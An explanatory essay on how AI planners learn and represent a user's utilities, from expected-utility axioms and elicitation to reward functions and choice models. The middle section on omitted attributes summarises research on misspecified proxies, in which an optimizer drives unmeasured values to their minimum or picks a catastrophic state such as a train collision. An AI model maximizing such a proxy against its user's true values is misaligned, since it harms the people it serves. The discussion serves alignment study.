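# How an AI planner models the utilities of the person it acts for

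## Why acting for someone begins with their utilities

An AI planner chooses a course of action by working out what each option could lead to. Many planners act for a user, who lives with the outcome, when they book a journey, search for an apartment, or advise a patient on a medical test. Such a planner needs to know how likely each plan is to bring about each outcome and how much the user values each outcome. Decision theorists represent these values with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the probability-weighted average of these numbers ranks risky options as the user would.

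The standard mathematics of utility goes back to a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with a forerunner in a 1926 paper by Frank Ramsey. AI researchers later studied how a machine can learn one person's utilities without asking too many questions, a practical problem that the mathematics leaves open. They call this problem preference elicitation.

### The decision problem

A compact statement of the problem comes from Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. The planner has a finite set *D* of possible decisions, which may be single actions or whole policies with conditional steps. There is a finite set *S* of outcomes, where an outcome is a complete description, for the purposes of the decision, of how things turn out. For each decision *d* there is a probability Pr_d(*s*) that outcome *s* results. And there is the user's utility function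 *u*, which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. The *expected utility* of a decision is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability under that decision:

EU(d, u) = Σ_s Pr_d(s) · u(s)

The planner should make the decision that maximizes this sum. Any plan with uncertain effects is a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes, so choosing a plan means choosing which lottery the user faces.

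Boutilier assumes that the planner already knows the available decisions and their probable effects, but it may know very little about *u*. The formula weights each outcome's utility by its probability, so an outcome that no available plan can produce adds nothing to the sum, and the planner has no reason to ask about it.

The choice between two plans can depend on a single unknown utility. Suppose a traveller has to reach another city tonight. She likes a direct flight best, a slower train second, and being stranded least, so we can set their utilities at 1, *u*, and 0, with *u* somewhere between 0 and 1. One plan books the train, which we assume is certain to run. The other books the flight, which leaves with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the airline cancels it after the last train has gone, and she is stranded.

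EU(train plan) = u

EU(flight plan) = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8

The train plan is better by 0.1 if *u* is 0.9, but the flight plan is better by 0.2 if *u* is 0.6. Travellers with these two values of *u* rank the three outcomes in the same order, so a planner given only that order could not tell which ticket to book.

The break-even value of *u* is always the probability that the flight leaves, so the two travellers need different tickets only when that probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. If it rises to 0.95, both should fly, and if it falls to 0.5, both should take the train. The planner never needs the exact value of *u*. In the example, it only needs to know whether *u* is above or below 0.8, which is much easier to learn.

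### Where the numbers come from

It is not obvious that a person's attitude to risky options should fit into one number per outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when it does. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for expected utility to reproduce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives four conditions, or axioms:

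- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A in her eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance.
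- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C. What two lotteries have in common does not affect the choice between them.

The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. The utilities summarize her preferences, and she doesn't need to calculate anything or have numbers in her head.

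One step of the proof also provides a way to measure utilities. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on utility theory, sketches the proof, starting by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome *x*, continuity guarantees a probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between getting *x* for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of *x* is defined as that *p*. We can then replace each outcome in any complicated lottery with the best-or-worst lottery that the person finds equally good. By independence, she is indifferent to the replacement. Multiplying out the probabilities leaves a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Its chance of the best outcome is the sum of the original probabilities times the utilities, which is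 the original lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, she prefers whichever original lottery has the higher expected utility.

The search for the indifference probability *p* is called the *standard gamble*. Chajewska, Koller and Parr describe a medical version in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). The interviewer asks a patient to imagine that she has a condition that limits her activities. The interviewer then asks whether she would take a new drug, taken once, that cures the condition with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer repeats the question with different values of *p* until her answer changes. If it changes at 0.9, life with the condition has utility 0.9 on a scale from death at 0 to a cure at 1.

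The flight plan in the travel example is a standard gamble about the train, with *p* at 0.8. If the traveller turns it down, the planner learns that her *u* is at least 0.8 and that it should book the train.

A standard gamble measures only where an outcome lies between two anchors. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change that position. Suppose the planner multiplies the traveller's utilities by 10 and adds 5, which raises the flight from 1 to 15, the train from 0.9 to 14, and being stranded from 0 to 5. The flight plan now has expected utility 0.8 · 15 + 0.2 · 5 = 13, still below the train's 14. Every other comparison between lotteries also stays the same, which is what mathematicians mean when they call the utility function unique up to a positive linear transformation. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are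 for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Two users may both give the train a utility of 0.9 even though being stranded would be a calamity for one and a nuisance for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that utilities measured in this way do not permit comparisons between people. This is not a problem for a planner that serves one user, but adding up the utilities of two users requires some further assumption.

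The French economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known counterexample to the independence axiom. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and a person chooses between two options. L1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while L2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. In a second choice, L3 and L4 pay the same as L1 and L2 respectively on tickets 1 to 34, but nothing on tickets 35 to 100. Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they don't want to risk losing a sure $2,400, but prefer L3 to L4 because they may well get nothing either way. No utility function over the prizes fits both preferences, because preferring L2 requires 0.34 · u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0), and preferring L3 requires the reverse.

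Decision theorists disagree about whether such people are making a mistake. The Allais pattern seems to arise because people are drawn to a sure thing, and a standard gamble always compares a sure thing with a risk. The utilities it measures may therefore be too high for middle outcomes when a planner uses them in decisions where nothing is certain. This is a reason to treat them with some caution, but it doesn't give the planner another way to weigh a better outcome against a worse risk.

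### Why the valuation comes first

A planner can reuse the probabilities in a decision problem from one person to the next, but not the utilities. The chance that the flight leaves is the same for everyone who holds a ticket, so a planner that has learned it from one year's records can apply it to every customer. Chajewska and colleagues write that in medicine, analysts know how to obtain probabilities from experts or data but have to elicit utilities afresh for each person they advise. In *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, Boutilier (2009) likewise holds that preferences vary much more widely than the dynamics of a problem, meaning how actions lead to results.

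Some probabilities are personal too. The chance of catching a connection, for example, depends on how fast the passenger walks. But a planner can estimate such a probability from facts about the person and then check the estimate against what happened. Utilities are harder to check this way, because a record of cancelled flights doesn't show how much each passenger minded.

Even a clinician who knew every probability exactly would not always know what to recommend. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, an article on decisions for patients who can no longer decide for themselves, observes that in many cases no single option is medically superior. The choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the different risks and outcomes.

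A planner also cannot avoid making a valuation. In the example, a planner that books the train acts as though *u* were at least 0.8, and one that books the flight acts as though it were at most 0.8. This holds even for a planner whose code contains no utilities, such as one that always picks the fastest route or the cheapest fare. Its designers have still supplied a valuation, but without examining it.

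Advice on prenatal testing is a real example. Chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis can detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both increase the risk of miscarriage. The probability of an abnormality rises with the mother's age. According to Chajewska and colleagues, clinicians often used one "universal" utility function for everyone because utilities vary between patients and have many parameters. One result was the recommendation that all women over 35 have a test.

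A simplified model of the decision shows what the recommendation assumes. Let *q* be the probability of an abnormality at a given age and *r* the added risk of miscarriage. Let *b* be the utility a woman gains if the test reveals an abnormality, and *m* the utility she loses if it causes a miscarriage. Testing has the higher expected utility when *q · b* is greater than *r · m*, that is, when *m/b* is smaller than *q/r*. Since *q* rises with age, the age at which testing becomes the better choice depends on a woman's own ratio *m/b*. A cut-off at 35 treats every woman as if her ratio equalled the value of *q/r* at 35. A woman who could do nothing with the result, or who dreads a miscarriage far more than most, therefore receives advice based on a ratio that isn't hers. This assumption is hard to see because the rule mentions only age and so reads like a statement about probabilities.

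The full model also includes factors such as the accuracy of each test and the chance of a later pregnancy. Chajewska and colleagues analysed it and found that the best course of action depended considerably on the patient's utilities, particularly her attitude to the two risks just described.

The argument doesn't show that every planner has a definite hidden utility function. A single choice reveals only a range of possible utilities, and a series of choices may fit no utility function at all. Suppose a planner books the train when the flight has a 0.8 chance of leaving, and on another day, for the same traveller and the same three outcomes, books the flight when the chance is 0.7. The first booking is right only if the train's utility, *u*, is at least 0.8, and the second only if *u* is at most 0.7. No value of *u* meets both conditions, so at least one booking was a mistake, whoever the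 traveller is. An explicit model of her utilities would have prevented this inconsistency.

The user's utilities come first logically, though not necessarily in time. Until a planner knows or assumes something about her values, it has no basis for judging one plan better for her than another. But it can start planning before it knows her utilities fully. Chajewska and colleagues alternate between analysing the decision and questioning the user, and Boutilier stresses that a planner can often find the best decision without full knowledge of the utilities, so acting on partial knowledge is the normal case.

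### Obeying instructions

A sceptic might reply that the planner could simply follow instructions, and that it doesn't need to know *u* to obey "book the flight". This approach has clear advantages, since the traveller has authorised the action herself and can easily check whether the planner did what she asked.

The difficulty begins when circumstances differ from those she had in mind. The University of Toronto notes give the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. There may be no coffee, a thirty-minute wait, or some chance that nobody has made any. Neither the order nor a goal such as "coffee" specifies whether orange juice would then do. The user could try to cover such cases in advance. The traveller might say, "Book the flight if it has at least a 0.8 chance of leaving, and otherwise the train." This instruction covers every probability by stating her utility for the train. An instruction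 complete enough to replace the utility function contains the same information in another form.

Medicine has tried written instructions on a large scale with advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments over software that would predict such wishes, notes that most people never write a directive, and that existing ones often fail to address the situation that arises. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) argue in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that no directive, however detailed, will give clear instructions for every clinical scenario. Obeying instructions works well in the situations they cover, but in others the planner has to work out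 what the user would have said, and for this it needs to know her values.

### Relying on good will

Medicine also has evidence on whether it is enough for the planner to care about the user and sincerely try to do what she would want. When patients lose the capacity to decide, doctors turn to surrogates, usually close relatives. Under the governing standard, *substituted judgement*, the surrogate must choose as the patient would have chosen. Few planners will ever have an adviser who knows the user as well, or is as devoted to her, as a close relative is to a patient.

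*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies used similar methods. Researchers described a hypothetical scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked patients whether they would want a given treatment. Separately, they asked each surrogate to predict the patient's answer. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right 68% of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than legal next of kin.

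Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a review of dementia care, found a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the studies between 64% and 75%. Its table includes studies from as far back as 1994, so the two reviews probably share some. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 and over, from 2019 and 2020, and compared what respondents believed about their partners' wishes with the partners' own answers. Between 35% and 81% of answers were correct, depending on the topic. Some topics required an exact match on a four-point scale, which reduced accuracy on those topics, but 27.3% of respondents were still wrong on the simpler question of resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or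 very well.

Even these percentages may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because in many scenarios nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Five is a very small sample, but those were the patients for whom knowing the individual would have made a difference.

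Shalowitz and colleagues set out to make a similar comparison. They used opinion surveys to write a crude rule: assume that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise assume that the patient does not. On the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. This offers some reassurance to anyone who has to rely on a default valuation, at least for questions on which most people agree. The surrogates' good will did not measurably improve their average accuracy over the rule's.

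It is less clear whether conversation helps. The 2006 review found that earlier discussion of the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy. Yet Clayton and colleagues tabulate a 1998 study by Sulmasy of 300 pairs, which found that the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high when patient and surrogate had talked about end-of-life care in detail. They also list a 2008 study by Moorman of 2,750 pairs, which found that discussion reduced how often surrogates were unsure, but not how often they were wrong. Perhaps only quite specific conversations give surrogates the information they need.

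All of this evidence comes from hypothetical cases in which the surrogates had to answer without consulting the patient. Most planners can ask their user questions, and the studies give no reason to think that a well-meaning planner that asks good questions would do as badly. The studies are evidence that good intentions can't replace information about what the person wants.

Someone who means well can also aim at something other than the user's utilities. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates attended more to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Surrogates who do aim at the preferences may still choose wrongly because of their own attitude to risk. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they ought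 to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and the study raises the possibility that their errors came from differing risk preferences and not from misreading what the partner wanted. A husband may know that his wife likes the flight best, the train next and being stranded least, and still book her the wrong ticket, because he would accept a 0.8 chance of getting the flight over a certain train and she would not.

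## Deciding what counts as an outcome

The earlier example had three outcomes: the traveller took the flight, took the train, or was stranded. A real booking could turn out in many more ways. The flight could leave three hours late, the train could be so full that she has to stand, and either ticket could cost more than she wanted to spend. Before a planner can learn what utility she gives an outcome, someone has to decide which of these differences to include in an outcome's description. Two results with the same description get the same utility, so a difference the description leaves out has no effect on the choice of plan.

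Designers have assigned utilities to final states, histories and lists of attributes. A *final state* describes the world when the plan has finished. For example, a traveller is in another city at eleven at night with £40 left. A *history* records every state along the way, including three hours on an airport floor that the final state omits. A list of *attributes* contains only the variables someone chose to include, such as price, arrival time and number of changes.

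Histories leave out the least, but there are far too many of them. If a planner records a single yes-or-no fact at each of 20 moments, there are 2²⁰ possible histories, more than a million, and nobody could answer a standard gamble about each. A usable description has to be shorter, but it is hard to shorten one without losing something the user cares about.

### Goals as utility functions

Early AI planners mostly worked from goals. The user described the state she wanted, and any plan that reached such a state counted as good as any other. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed the proceedings of three 1990s planning conferences and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and clearly defined success. Of these, 55 defined success as reaching the goal.

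A goal is itself a utility function, one with only two values. For a goal *G* and a history *c*:

U(c) = 1 if G is true at the end of c, and 0 otherwise

The expected utility of a plan is then the total probability of the histories that end with *G* true, which is the plan's chance of success. Haddawy and Hanks showed in earlier work that two-valued functions are the only ones for which a better chance of success always means a higher expected utility. To see why, suppose the user likes one successful history more than another. One plan is certain to produce the history she likes less, while a second produces the one she likes more with probability 0.999 and otherwise fails. The first plan has the better chance of reaching the goal, but she will prefer the second if the risk of failure is small enough.

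If a planner's goal is "be in the other city tonight", the flight and the train both satisfy it, so both get a utility of 1. Only the train is certain to run, so the planner books it for everyone, including travellers who would be better off risking the flight.

Haddawy and Hanks object that a strict goal applies only to the end of the plan, makes a near miss a total failure, and leaves out what it takes to succeed. A user can't tell a planner that accepts only strict goals that the deadline is noon but five past would do, or that she wants three library books but would still like two of them if the third is out on loan.

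Planners still use goals despite these objections because goals help them find plans. If the goal is to have a parcel at the depot, the planner can look for actions that put parcels at depots, then for actions that make those possible, working backwards. A utility function that only returns a number for a finished history gives no such guidance, so the planner has to propose complete plans, work out everything each could lead to, and compare the results. Haddawy and Hanks therefore wanted a utility function that kept the goal explicit.

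### Partial success, deadlines and costs

They begin by giving intermediate values to partial success. In their example, the goal is to have block B on top of a red block. The utility is 0 if B is on nothing, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 1 if it is on a red one. Some goals should stay all-or-nothing. If a truck must be loaded and fuelled by seven, doing only one of the two is no use, so any state without both done by then gets 0.

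Time enters through weights. In their longest example, a planner has to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse. The deadline is 240 minutes away, and deliveries lose value steadily after it until minute 280, when they become worthless. Number the minutes of this window from 1 to 40, count anything that arrives early as arriving in minute 1, and let *xᵢ* be the tons delivered in minute *i*. After simplification, their function is:

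U_G = Σᵢ (41 − i)/82 · xᵢ

A ton is worth 40/82, or about 0.49, in the first minute and 1/82, or about 0.01, in the last. Suppose plan P1 has an even chance of delivering two tons in minute 1 or one ton in each of minutes 1 and 2. Plan P2 delivers both tons in minute 1 with probability 0.4 and both in minute 2 with probability 0.6. The expected utilities are about 0.970 for P1 and 0.961 for P2, so the planner prefers P1, which delivers more of the load at the deadline.

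The last ingredient is the cost of resources. Haddawy and Hanks add a term for fuel:

U = U_G + 0.02 · U_R

Here U_R rises towards 1 as the truck uses less fuel. The weight of 0.02 means that the user would accept very little lateness to save fuel. Delaying a two-ton load by one minute lowers the utility by 2/82, or about 0.024, which is more than the entire fuel term can contribute. This might surprise a user who thought she had told the planner to be careful with fuel, and the comparison is a useful check on any weight of this kind.

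This structure also saves computation, because the planner can bound the utility of a partial plan and abandon it once its best case is worse than another plan's worst case. On a version of the tomato problem with 41 possible plans, their DRIPS planner calculated the expected utility of only 12.

Writing the utility as a sum assumes that the value of one delivery doesn't depend on the others, a form of independence between attributes. Whether this holds can depend on how the designer defines the attributes. Suppose the warehouse wants 100 tons and has no use for more. If the attribute is "tons delivered this hour", the value of ten more tons at seven in the evening depends on whether the 100 have already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks replace this attribute with "tons delivered this hour that do not take the total past 100". Surplus tomatoes then add nothing to the attribute, so the utility can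 again be written as a sum.

To get the weights from a user, Haddawy and Hanks imagine asking for a comparison between a certain small delivery in the first minute and a standard gamble, which yields either deliveries spread evenly over all 40 minutes or no delivery at all. Their imaginary user is indifferent when the evenly spread deliveries have a probability of 2/41. Real people are unlikely to be that exact, and if a planner fits a line through a few such answers, their errors will affect its weights for every minute of the window.

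### Adding up rewards over time

The tomato function gives each minute's delivery a value and adds up the values. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical feedback, generally uses the same method. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or step, and the planner maximizes the expected total, often after shrinking later rewards by a discount factor. If the world has 10 possible states, a reward function over states needs 10 numbers, while a utility function over histories of 20 steps would need 10²⁰.

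If preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a suitable reward always exists, provided it may depend on the entire past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets the reward for each step equal to the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. When the planner adds up these differences, everything cancels except the utility of the whole history. But the planner must remember everything that has happened to work out the next reward. A *Markov reward* requires less memory because it depends only on the latest step.

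Some ordinary preferences cannot be expressed by a Markov reward. Suppose the traveller drives to either the station or the airport, leaves her car there, and goes on by train or plane. She doesn't mind which, but she wants to come home the same way to get back to her car. Let each journey's reward depend only on its direction and means of transport. The reward for returning by train must then be larger than the reward for returning by plane if she went out by train, and smaller if she flew out. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, and discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both return rewards without changing their order.

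This example has the same form as one in Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where the task is to keep moving in one direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. They prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether we define a task as a set of acceptable policies (rules that assign an action to every state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment or determine that none exists. They ran one of these algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Random sets are probably odder than what users want, so we can't infer from this how often the problem arises in practice.

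*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but not the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. Bowling and colleagues supply such conditions by adding a fifth axiom to the usual four. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same first step *t* in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step:

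u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

An early step can therefore make later differences matter less, but it can never reverse them. The traveller with the parked car breaks this rule because going out by plane instead of by train reverses her ranking of the two ways home. If the axiom holds, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest, so the utility is a discounted sum of rewards.

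A planner can ignore one kind of counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which one policy must rank above another even though the two differ only in a state that the system never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that both policies lead to identical histories, so a person who cares about how things turn out has no reason to prefer either.

Adding the car's location to the state solves the problem of the parked car. The planner can then reward a return by train when the car is at the station and a return by plane when it is at the airport. Designers can often fix a reward function this way, by adding the relevant part of the history to the current state.

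Adding detail to the outcomes doesn't let a utility function represent a cap on average spending. Suppose a user wants the fastest trip whose *expected* cost is at most £100. She prefers a slow trip at £100 to a fast one at £150, which is over the cap. If each option instead has an even chance of being replaced by the same free trip, the expected costs fall to £50 and £75. Both options are now within the cap, so she prefers the one with the fast trip. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no utility function fits her preferences. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained decision problems in general. The planner could ask whether she really means a cap on the average or wants to avoid large bills. A utility function can express the second preference.

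### When the description leaves something out

A designer can add the car's location to the state only after realizing that it matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a planner optimizes a utility function that omits some attributes the user cares about.

In one model, a state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and the user's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls, and each attribute has a minimum below which it can't go. The planner receives a *proxy*, a utility function that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. It then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

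If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. While an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the planner can lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the process has not yet converged.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100, which stands for the limits on users' attention and on screen space. The designer can measure revenue and engagement most easily, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose the minimum for each attribute is 0, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

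| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true utility rise together at first, so a designer who checked the results early would be pleased. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising, but the true utility falls and ends below where it started.

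The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimizing the proxy will eventually push the user below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy only if the states that are both feasible and at least as good as any chosen level form a compact set. Roughly, a big enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute and costs that don't shrink to zero are enough to guarantee this.

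These assumptions describe a planner that can change the world without limit. A planner that picks from forty listed itineraries can do no more harm than the worst of them. It can still pick the worst itinerary if the user hates changing trains and the proxy includes only price and arrival time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the planner to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, but they concede that this is hard when nobody has a list of the attributes to protect. The second is for the user to update the proxy as the world changes, so that at each stage it contains the attributes that currently give her the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommender example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, but at the midpoint all four attributes are equal and she should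 stop. Updating the proxy works only if the planner doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for her to react. Combining the two remedies, by trading the most valuable attribute against the least valuable at each stage and holding the others fixed, leads to the best feasible state.

Later work has questioned whether omission is the right thing to worry about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection to the result, which is that a proxy may include every attribute and still be too simple. They show that a complete list of attributes does not guarantee safety. In their simplest model, there are finitely many states, and training ensures that the planner's utilities differ from the user's in at most a given share of them. If the user considers no state perfect, one wrong utility is enough to allow a catastrophe.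 In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The planner has the right utilities for three, but assigns 1.0 instead of 0 to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a strong optimizer will choose the collision. This proves that a disastrous proxy can meet this training condition, but not that training is likely to produce one.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that a proxy's reliability depends on whether exceptionally good options are more common than exceptionally large errors in the proxy. If they are, picking the options that score highest on the proxy still finds good ones. If large errors are more common, the highest scorers are mostly mistakes, and choosing more strictly can leave the user worse off. A planner can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal for its own sake. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating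 Means as Ends* (2025), the reward is correct everywhere except in one state, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Giving that state a twentieth of the goal's reward is enough to make the planner stay there indefinitely.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a designer could never supply enough information to make a fixed objective over outcomes safe for a sufficiently capable system. They recommend limiting the system's capabilities, and prove that under their conditions the right limit both prevents catastrophe and yields good outcomes. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the recommender example, stopping short of full optimisation is appealing because true utility peaks midway.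 But a designer who can't measure diversity or well-being can't directly tell where that peak is.

### Attributes that the user defines

Sometimes the missing attribute is one that only the user can define. A car buyer may want a "safe" car, but the catalogue lists airbags, crash-test ratings and weight, and buyers can disagree about which of these make a car safe. Boutilier's *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* treats this as learning a concept. The planner assumes that "safe" stands for some unknown combination of catalogue attributes, and that a car that fits the buyer's definition gets a utility bonus. It can ask her whether she considers a particular car safe and which of two cars she prefers.

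The planner needs only as much of the definition as the decision requires. Suppose it knows that this buyer insists on side airbags, but not whether she also requires a top crash rating or a heavy body. Three cars are for sale, and a safe one gains a bonus of 0.3:

- Car A has all three features and a utility of 0.5 before the bonus.
- Car B has airbags and a top rating but is light, with a utility of 0.6 before the bonus.
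- Car C has no side airbags and a utility of 0.7.

Car A is safe under every definition still possible, so its total is 0.8, and Car C stays at 0.7. Car B reaches 0.9 if she accepts light cars as safe and stays at 0.6 if she doesn't. The planner should ask whether she would call Car B safe, then recommend B if she would and A if she wouldn't. It doesn't need to find out whether she requires a top rating, because A and B both have one.

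If the bonus were only 0.05, Car C would be best whatever she meant by "safe", and the planner could skip the question. The size of the bonus is usually uncertain too, so the planner has to weigh asking what she means against asking how much she cares about safety.

The method works only if the catalogue includes the attributes that make up her concept. If she trusts one make because her mother walked away from a crash in it, the planner can't reproduce her judgement from airbags and weight, and will need to add the make to its list of attributes.

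## Rankings, cardinal utilities and incomplete preferences

Once a designer has decided how to describe outcomes, the planner still has to learn how the user values them. It can store her values as a *ranking*, which orders the outcomes from best to worst, or as a *cardinal* utility function, which also records how large the gaps between them are. Rankings are much easier to collect, because most people can say which of two apartments they prefer, but far fewer can say by how much.

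### When a ranking is enough

If the outcome of every plan is certain, the planner can choose the achievable outcome that the user ranks highest. It can store the ranking as any numbers that keep the same order. Giving three apartments the values 3, 2 and 1 leads to the same choices as giving them 100, 2 and 1. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* when only the order of its values matters.

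A ranking sometimes settles a choice between lotteries too. Suppose a user has ranked three apartments, and the planner can apply for them in three ways, which give her different chances of ending up in each:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |

Strategy 1 is better than Strategy 2 for anyone with this ranking, since it offers a larger chance of the first choice and of getting at least the second. Strategies 1 and 3 are harder to compare, because Strategy 1 gives a better chance of the first choice but Strategy 3 rules out the third. With utilities of 1, *u* and 0, as for the flight and the train, Strategy 3 is better when 0.45 + 0.55*u* exceeds 0.50 + 0.40*u*, which happens when *u* is above 1/3. The planner therefore has to know whether the difference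 in utility between the third choice and the second is more than a third of the difference between the third and the first, which the ranking doesn't show.

Differences in utility can matter even without uncertainty. Suppose the planner has a fixed budget for a year's travel and can buy the user either a bed on one overnight journey or better seats on three short ones. She would welcome each of the four upgrades, but the planner can't tell from this whether she values the bed more than the three seats together.

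### Turning choices into scores

Software often derives numbers from plain choices, most commonly with the *Bradley–Terry model*. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. Each option *i* has a score *sᵢ*, and the probability that a person chooses *i* over *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

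P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

We can also run the formula backwards, from the frequency of choices to the scores:

sᵢ − sⱼ = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If a person chooses each option half the time, the difference in scores is 0. It is about 1.1 if she chooses *i* 75% of the time, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so only the differences are meaningful.

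Statisticians often call these scores utilities, but their differences measure how reliably a person chooses one option over another, which need not match how much better she thinks it is. Suppose a traveller takes $101 over $100, $102 over $101, and a train over being stranded, each 99% of the time. The scores in each pair then differ by 4.6. These differences add, so $102 scores 9.2 above $100, twice the gap between the train and being stranded. A planner that added these scores as though they were utilities would leave her stranded if that saved her two dollars.

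How reliably a person chooses between two options depends on how easy they are to compare, as well as on how far apart they are in value. Two sums of money are very easy to compare, so people choose reliably between them even when the sums are close in value. The scores would be proportional to utilities if every choice were equally prone to error, because the frequency of a person's choices would then depend only on the difference in value between the options.

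Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice frequency, but the Bradley–Terry model derives all 45 frequencies from nine independent differences in score. This lets it predict choices between options that nobody has compared, but it also means the model gets cycles wrong.

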